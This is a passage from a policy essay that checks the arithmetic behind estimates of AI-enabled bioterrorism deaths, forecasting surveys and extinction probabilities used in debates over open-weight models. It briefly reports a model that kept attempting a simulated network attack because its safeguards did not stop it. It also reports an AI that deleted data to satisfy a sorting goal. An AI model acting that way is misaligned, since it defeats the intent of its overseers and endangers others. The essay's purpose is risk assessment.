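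Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not sign. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, he opposed a ban but called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He worries that in biology an attacker could move quickly while the defence takes years. He wrote that whether open models add to the risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

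Government testers had already examined Kimi K3 for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for the best earlier open model and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

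An estimate of marginal risk needs comparisons like these. To turn them into expected losses, someone would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how many real networks are as weakly defended as the simulated one, and what each break-in would cost. The testers did not attempt this. Amodei's proposal has the same limitation in biology, because tests can measure how much a model helps a novice but not how many people would make an attempt, which was Greenblatt's main uncertainty.

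The blogger Scott Alexander comes closer to a harm estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He takes some comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, where the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero. A median of zero is compatible with Greenblatt's figure. If open release raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.33 percentage points, about 299 years in 300 bring no extra pandemic, so the median number of extra deaths per year is zero even though the mean is about 100,000.

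Besides the median, Alexander's argument relies on his expectation that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks the first AI-assisted attack would therefore probably kill very few people, and that governments would then ban open models in a panic. If he is right, the worst outcomes become much less likely and 100,000 is too high. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late for any model people had already downloaded. Like Greenblatt, he would not spend political effort on banning open weights, and he reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral.

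The US government has made policy on open-weight models without a published estimate of expected harm. Hess reported in August that the White House had exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). By mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Hedlin thought the question of what the government should do about open models had received "surprisingly little attention" (2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Some campaigners deliberately set that question aside. danielms, who works for a company that serves such models, argued in November that halting the most advanced AI development does not require a ban on open weights (2026, *Open Weight Models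 are not the immediate problem*).

A harm estimate could still inform the choice. Hedlin cites a British government finding that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If the gap in biology is similar, open models will soon match any dangerous ability that closed models acquire, and a rule could at most lengthen the delay. Each extra month would save about 8,000 expected lives on Greenblatt's figure, or 2,500 on the inputs he wrote down. None of these contributions to the 2026 debate makes that calculation. Lengthening the delay would also require a rule that binds developers in China, and Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (November 2026) whether a ban could be implemented.

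## A six-factor model of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Greenblatt's main uncertainty was how many people would try to start a pandemic and have the skill to do it. In 2025 Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, made the same kind of estimate much more carefully. He wrote down every factor, gave each one a 90% range and paid eleven people to review the result.

Righetti considers only lone wolves, meaning individuals or very small groups who release a virus to start an epidemic. His model leaves out states, larger organisations and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. It has six factors:

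people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths = expected deaths a year

Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Operational success is the share of those who could also carry out the plan in the real world without anyone stopping them. Intent is the chance that such a person tries in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, Righetti's threshold for an epidemic. The last factor is the number of deaths if that happens.

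The first four factors have different values for three groups of people. Where AI changes a value in Righetti's main scenario, the new value appears after the arrow.

| Factor | PhD biologists | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
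| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, escalation is 20% and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the factor with the best evidence. Righetti estimated it by scaling up American statistics on degrees and savings to the whole world. The deaths factor also draws on plenty of data from past natural pandemics, but nobody knows whether a deliberate pandemic would be similar.

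The estimate for laboratory success is much less certain. For highly skilled people, the only published estimate that Righetti found was 55–75%. A forecasting survey implied 11% for PhD biologists, and error rates in unrelated technical work, such as surgery, implied about 13%. He settled on 20%.

To estimate operational success, Righetti looked at heists, plots against American presidents and terrorists' past attempts to get unconventional weapons. His report gives the value for graduates as 26% in the results tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The tables label this factor as the share of people who would be caught, but the arithmetic treats it as the share who would not. If 50% is right for both less expert groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario is about 2%, roughly twice the published figure.

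Righetti bases his estimate for escalation largely on private conversations with experts. He multiplies three smaller guesses of 40%, 50% and 80% to get 16%, which he rounds to 20%.

The estimate of intent is probably the hardest to improve. Some answers in the forecasting survey were as high as 100 per million a year, more than 300 times the value Righetti chose for PhD biologists. He suspected that those respondents had misread the question, and he relied more on the record of terrorism and other rare violence.

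That record allows a rough check. Multiplying the number of people in each group by their intent gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, nearly all by people who would fail. A database that Righetti cites lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind from 1993 to 2024, or about 0.4 a year. Public records miss some attempts, so the sixfold gap doesn't refute the model. Some specialists told Righetti that the true American rate for the poison ricin was more than 30 times the recorded one. But anyone who thinks the records are nearly complete should lower Righetti's figures for intent.

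### What the AI scenario changes

Righetti's main scenario is an AI system that, before anyone adds safeguards, passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security specialists rates as satisfactory.

With such a system available, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. At $8.75 million a life, in line with American government practice, the 12,000 extra deaths come to $105 billion a year, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion.

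The probabilities are easy to reproduce from the table. For PhD biologists without AI help:

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 = 0.6% a year

The other two groups bring the chance of a release to 0.8%. A fifth of releases start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%, close to the published 0.15%. Making Righetti's changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
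|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhD biologists' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The other two thirds come from three further judgements about what such an AI system would do. These judgements are reasonable, since a system that can teach a graduate would probably help a biologist too, and people are more likely to attempt something that has become easier. But even if a trial of graduates found exactly the 10-point gain that Righetti describes, it would not test any of the three.

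The planning test has no effect on the result. Righetti assumes that better plans would raise operational success, but that the people AI newly enables would be less able to begin with, and that these effects roughly cancel. An AI system that passed only the laboratory test would therefore get the same estimate.

### A median presented as an expected value

The death toll is harder to reproduce than the probability:

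0.010 × 2,500,000 = 25,000 deaths a year

Righetti's figure is 14,000. Without AI help there is a similar gap, between 3,750 from the multiplication and 2,000 in the report.

The gap arises because the report mixes two kinds of average. Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. According to the caption of his headline chart, the central figures are 50th percentiles, so 14,000 is the median of the runs, although he calls it "expected deaths" in the text. But the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean.

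For this factor the choice makes a large difference. Righetti gives the size of an epidemic a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths and a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying his unrounded probability, 1.05%, by the median gives 10,500 deaths a year, while using his 2.5 million gives about 26,000. The published figure is between the two, closer to the result for the median.

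A decision-maker who wants expected harm should not use the 14,000 figure. The 25,000 figure is closer but still too low, because the 1.0% is a median and the mean probability is higher. Using 2.5 million deaths throughout, though only a partial correction, raises the deaths added by the AI system to 21,250 a year and their cost to $186 billion at the same value per life.

The discrepancy grows with the uncertainty. In a more severe scenario, where AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses, Righetti raises the deaths per epidemic to 10 million, with a range of 100,000 to 100 million. Multiplying by the yearly probability of 1.3% gives 130,000 deaths a year, but the report's figure is 52,000.

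None of these numbers describes a typical year, because each run of the simulation already averages over years with and without an epidemic.

### What the reviewers agreed on

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose specialists whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each reviewer gave a range for every factor, then saw the result calculated from their answers and could override it with a final judgement.

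The reviewers' median estimate for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year in the AI scenario, and their median estimate for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti says these results mostly match his own but are somewhat lower. That is fair for the totals, given that the reviewers' 90% range for deaths ran from 550 to 250,000.

They agree much less about the extra deaths, the ones an AI policy could prevent. Subtracting the medians gives 12,000 a year for Righetti, 6,000 for the reviewers together and 2,000 for the six specialists, whose median rose from 5,000 to 7,000. At $8.75 million a life, the specialists' increase comes to about $18 billion a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure. Subtracting medians is crude and six people are a small group, but their answers give little support to the $100 billion estimate.

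The reviewers' answers were also not independent of Righetti's. They had read a draft that explained his reasoning, and they entered their numbers into an online version of his model. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Righetti acknowledges that giving people this much information may anchor them to it. The review is good evidence that specialists could follow the whole argument without finding a mistake that changed the scale of the estimate, but much weaker evidence that the scale is right, because eleven people who start from the same draft can share its errors.

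The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and on several factors one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The ranges were wider for questions further from the data. The median range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

### A larger survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is a better check, because its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. The institute asked 46 specialists and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

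The fivefold rise is broadly similar to Righetti's sevenfold one. He says he made his estimate without knowing the survey's overall results, but he used its answers on individual factors, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

The specialists gave probabilities, and estimating deaths from these requires an assumption about how large the epidemic would be. The definition sets only a minimum of 100,000 deaths. Righetti's average is 2.5 million, and Greenblatt used 30 million, his figure for COVID-19.

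| Deaths per epidemic | Deaths a year at 0.3% | Deaths a year at 1.5% | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 2.5 million | 7,500 | 37,500 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 90,000 | 450,000 | 360,000 |

The same specialists' answers thus support anything from 1,200 to 360,000 extra deaths a year. The estimate reaches Greenblatt's 100,000 only if the average epidemic kills about 8.3 million people. Quoting the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% as a measure of harm leaves out the number of deaths per epidemic, which is the factor that matters most.

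The specialists surveyed also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of the most advanced models closed and protected the models against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

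That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save an expected 850 lives a year even if every epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people. At $8.75 million a life, the safeguards would be worth up to $7.4 billion a year. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, they would be worth up to $186 billion a year. Supporters of a measure that costs less than $7.4 billion a year therefore don't need to estimate the size of the epidemic, provided they trust the specialists' probabilities.

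These estimates should not be trusted too far. The specialists gave a higher risk, 1.5%, for an AI that does well on a written test than for one that has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The second risk should be higher, because making influenza is much closer to making a weapon. The respondents also underestimated AI progress. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

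### Evidence on the laboratory factor

Before Righetti's report, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had criticised the whole field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* for relying on speculative threat models. One of them, Sayash Kapoor, also opposes using extinction probabilities in policy. They noted that the early studies comparing AI with ordinary internet access had found no statistically significant advantage in planning an attack. They also argued that access to information is only one step, and that no study had connected it with the later steps. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain from intention to release.

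Righetti's model covers the whole chain, which addresses the complaint about structure, but most of the links still rest on his own judgement rather than on measurements. Even the estimated number of capable people varies. Peppin and colleagues quote 30,000 worldwide, citing earlier work by Righetti and another researcher, while Righetti's 2025 model gives 89,000 before any help from AI.

A laboratory trial, with Righetti as a senior author, has since tested one of the links. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters. The others could use only the internet.

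Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

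In Righetti's model, those AI systems add far fewer deaths than his scenario does. If laboratory success rises by a factor of 1.4 for graduates and others, and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by a tenth, and deaths rise from 2,000 a year to about 2,200. At the top of the interval, 2.62, deaths reach about 2,800. That is 200 to 800 extra deaths a year, compared with 12,000 in the scenario.

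This is a low estimate for today's models. AI has improved a lot since summer 2025, and people have had more practice using it. The trial also had so few successes that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. However, succeeding in the trial was easier than succeeding in the real world, because participants received their materials and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

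Righetti's own test, a trial with 100 participants, would also be limited by small numbers. Even if AI really raised the success rate from 1% to 11%, a trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. A company could run the trial, find no significant effect, and still have a model that meets his definition.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the trial's results with the predictions of 77 forecasters. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, five times the real figure. Virologists did worst, expecting 40%, while superforecasters expected 16%. Specialists' judgement is a main source for the estimate of laboratory success in Righetti's model, so the virologists' error is a reason to distrust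 that estimate, and perhaps to lower it.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is modest after such a large mistake, but it makes sense if most of the risk comes from people who are already experts. In Righetti's model, PhD biologists account for about three quarters of the risk when no one has AI help.

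The forecasters' other answers fit the model well. When they were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI makes success five times as likely, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In Righetti's model, multiplying the chance of laboratory success by five for graduates and others also doubles the risk.

Their starting point of 0.3% is harder to reconcile with the larger survey. They gave it months after o3 had matched the virologists, a result that the earlier specialists had said would mean a risk of 1.5%. The two groups were different people, and some of the later specialists may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the comparison suggests that people react more strongly to an imagined test result than to a real one. A forecast of the form "if AI passes this test, the risk will be 1.5%" may be a poor guide to what the same specialists would believe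 once AI had passed.

### OpenAI's threshold for severe harm

Righetti concludes that his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", the level of damage that the company's safety rules are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions ..." in economic damage.

The 12,000 extra deaths a year satisfy the first part if an annual average counts. The $100 billion does not satisfy the second, because it is less than "hundreds of billions" and consists entirely of the value placed on the lives lost, which is not what people usually mean by economic damage. Righetti estimates lost economic output separately, at $0.57 million per death, or about $7 billion a year for 12,000 deaths. The value placed on each life is also open to dispute. Righetti uses $8.75 million per life for simplicity,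 but in an appendix he marks a worldwide figure of $3 million as "preferred", which would reduce the total to $36 billion.

A bigger problem is that the definition describes how bad an event is, while 12,000 is a yearly average that includes many years with no epidemic. Every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people, so any of them would be severe harm, whether the yearly chance of one was 0.15% or 1.0%. And if an average of thousands of deaths a year were enough, the 2,000 that Righetti expects without help from AI would arguably qualify too.

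OpenAI therefore still has to decide how probable severe harm must be before it acts, and its definition gives no number. The company said in May 2026 that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day, refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" and also gives no probability.

Righetti's probabilities are more useful for that decision than his death toll, but they would not settle it. If OpenAI set its threshold at a 1% chance of such an epidemic each year, Righetti's estimate of 1.05% would be just above it and his reviewers' 0.6% would be below it. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to almost 13%.

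## Probabilities of human extinction as a ground for policy

Anyone who doubts Righetti's estimate can dispute one of its six factors. People who estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity usually give a single number without breaking it into factors. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. With 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to at least 820 million expected deaths. Almost any restriction on AI would seem worthwhile if it reduced that toll even slightly.

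In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that probabilities of human extinction from AI should be kept out of public policy. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

### No past cases and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the past records of similar drivers, who form the driver's reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Forecasters of extinction from AI have tried classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build AI far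 more capable than humans and whether people would lose control of it.

Plentiful data would not necessarily make extinction estimates reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal fits a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the trend holds over three powers of ten and the extrapolation extends it over another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

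Theory can make up for a lack of past cases when the physics is simple. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Nobody has a comparable model of either, so forecasters' estimates are what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

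An estimate of the probability of human extinction can change a lot without any news about AI. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* raises its writer's earlier estimate mainly because of a change in method, and says the old method wrongly cut the estimated risk more than tenfold.

### Testing the forecasters

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this point with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters predict different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts each must make for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

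Two common scoring rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.2%, and forecaster F reports 0.2% while forecaster G reports 1%. Neither rule penalizes G much. In 499 cases out of 500 the event doesn't happen, and the Brier penalties are 0.000004 for F and 0.0001 for G. Penalties on ordinary events are far larger (a 50% forecast gets 0.25 whatever happens), so luck on those events outweighs the difference between F and G.

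If G's floor is f, here 0.01, the forecasters differ only on a fraction f of events. On those events F's average advantage is roughly proportional to f under the logarithmic score and to f² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to the order of f² and f³. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size:

logarithmic score: 1/f⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts

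Brier score: 1/f⁶ = 1/0.01⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts

These figures are orders of magnitude, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration from a forecaster's record. But the result depends heavily on giving F and G different events. If they forecast the same events, they score the same on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 shared forecasts would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%, and a tester could ask about those alone. Bigger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. If the first forecaster had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only 5%.

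So a tester with enough time could find out who exaggerates small probabilities, but the test would have to use events such as coups or bank failures, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to extinction from AI. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to score. Some researchers avoid the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters may then stay close to the published medians from earlier exercises. Their case against trusting a forecaster's record therefore rests mostly on the lack of comparable events, and much less on the scoring rules.

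### Who gave the numbers, and to what question

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on numbers from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. For the superforecasters, that range ran from a value too close to zero to read off the chart to 1%.

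The form of the question can matter even more than who answers it. According to titotal, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The same group gave both answers, and at least one must be very inaccurate. Specialists may be harder to sway than graduates.

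Two surveys in 2026 produced higher figures, but for different outcomes. In February the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Most had chosen careers working on the risk, so they were likely to rate it highly. The question also covered futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%.

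The second survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June. It defined a catastrophe as an AI-related event in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to consider two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

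| Who answered | What they estimated, by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| College graduates, answering in percent | Extinction caused by AI | 2% |
| College graduates, answering "1 in X" | Extinction caused by AI | 1 in 30 million |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% |
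| AI experts, mid-2026, slow progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 2% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, rapid progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 10% |

The table's figures of 3% for 2022 and 25% for 2026 come from different people and refer to different outcomes, so the difference between them does not measure a rise over time.

The gap between the tournament's two groups matters for some decisions, but neither group's median is low enough to ignore. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. By the UK nuclear regulators' limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the AI experts' risk is unacceptable, while the superforecasters' is in the range that a nuclear operator would still have to reduce as far as practicable. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters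 more, because forecasting specialists have tended to beat subject experts. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices supports this, since the virologists' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'.

### Replies in defence of the numbers

Defenders of forecasting, including people who work for the forecasting site Metaculus, reply that forecasts can help with events that have few precedents. On 15 December 2021, the site's users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February, so the forecast was a better guide than the headline.

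Wars do have precedents, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in geopolitics. The defenders' better argument is that policymakers can identify warning signs of a catastrophe, get forecasts of them, and see who turns out to be right. The 2026 panel did some of this. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. These forecasts will be testable, but a good record on AI's progress doesn't guarantee good judgement about harm. The biology forecasters, for example, underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory.

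Numbers also let other people find contradictions. Someone might put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and say that such an attack would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack that raises the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the same person had called the risk "remote". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves used a number to explain what they meant by "techno-optimistic". When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, applied that label to her own 15% estimate, they wrote that the figure was about a thousand times too high for it, which implies a ceiling of about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

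In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), the law professor Tokson argues that regulators don't need exact probabilities. They have used rough estimates to act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although he admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater. When a technology carries a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

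Maximin still requires an estimate of probability. Almost any technology could cause a catastrophe in some imaginable scenario, so officials need at least a rough figure to decide which risks are nontrivial. The rule also gives no answer if extinction is possible under every policy, as it would be if a restriction only let a more reckless developer build the technology first. Tokson argues convincingly that governments may act without a precise number, but they still need some idea of how likely the harm is and whether their policy would reduce it.

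Tokson also disputes the claim that history is no guide to the probability of extinction. He would estimate separate probabilities that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that it fails to share human goals, and that extinction follows, and then multiply them. Some evidence bears on each. For example, computers already beat people at chess and Go. When its designers trained one AI system to sort data quickly, it found that deleting the data was quickest. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

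He doesn't put numbers on the parts, and if each could reasonably range from 10% to 90%, their product could range from 0.1% to 73%. Multiplying can also mislead when the parts are related. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how far success at one stage predicted success at the next. Splitting up the estimate still improves on Hubinger's single figure, because a critic can say which part is wrong.

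### The number implied by doing nothing

A government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and either decision makes sense only if certain probabilities are true. Suppose that a restriction would do as much harm as 82,000 deaths, through lost income and slower medical research. Counting only people alive today, the break-even value is a cut in the chance of extinction of 1 in 100,000:

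8.2 billion × 1/100,000 = 82,000 expected deaths avoided

Officials who reject the restriction as too harmful are assuming that it would lower the chance of human extinction by too little to outweigh the deaths it would cause, even if they never write down a figure. If they are wrong, rejecting it will cause more deaths in expectation than adopting it would.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify relying on the published probabilities, because the bet is about how much the policy changes the risk. A restriction that leaves a 10% chance of extinction at 10% saves nobody, while one that cuts a 0.1% chance to 0.09% saves 820,000 people in expectation. One reader commented under AI as Normal Technology's essay that it isn't clear what baseline the usual estimates assume. A forecaster can estimate the risk from an asteroid without counting human efforts to deflect it. AI has no obvious baseline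 without safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business.

The 2026 panel comes closest to the comparison a policymaker needs. Its median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Since such a catastrophe kills at least 820 million people, the difference of eight percentage points amounts to at least 66 million expected deaths. The experts who explained their answers thought that speed itself adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But the two scenarios could differ in many other ways, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask whether any particular law would change rapid progress to slow progress.

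### Who carries the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it. They leave underestimation out of their discussion because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This has some force as a principle about coercion. A company that loses money because it isn't allowed to release a model is entitled to a better reason than a specialist's hunch.

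Tokson objects to the underlying principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, because it would invalidate a huge share of existing law. Many safety rules also put the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. The people whom an AI catastrophe would kill haven't agreed to the risk either. Who should bear the burden of proof for AI depends partly on whether releasing a model is more like publishing a book or opening a reactor, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasts can't settle that.

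They also go further than the burden of proof allows. They write that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The second claim compares the probability of extinction with and without such policies, so it needs a reference class, a theory or a record as much as Hubinger's 10% does. If a restriction raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would add 82,000 expected deaths, which would be a strong objection to it. But they give no estimate and leave the argument to a later essay.

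Requiring one side to produce evidence first doesn't show which choice is safer when neither side has much, and if inaction also has an expected harm, the default choice may be the more dangerous one. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks. It seems more reasonable to require stronger evidence the greater a measure's downsides are and the harder it is to undo. A rule that companies must report serious accidents has only minor downsides, so a small and doubtful reduction in risk could justify it. A long ban on developing more capable AI would need good evidence that it would lower the risk, and a high probability of extinction isn't evidence of that.

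Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm across the whole range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should then also be good enough if the risk is high. Screening synthetic DNA orders probably passes both tests. A ban on advanced AI would do badly if the risk is negligible, as would leaving AI companies alone if the risk is high and a restriction would have reduced it.

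In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the drawbacks of drastic measures, propose ways to make society more resilient instead, and discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case in practice, because a government that neither restricts AI nor pays for resilience is relying on the risk being low.

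### Extinction probabilities in the autumn of 2026

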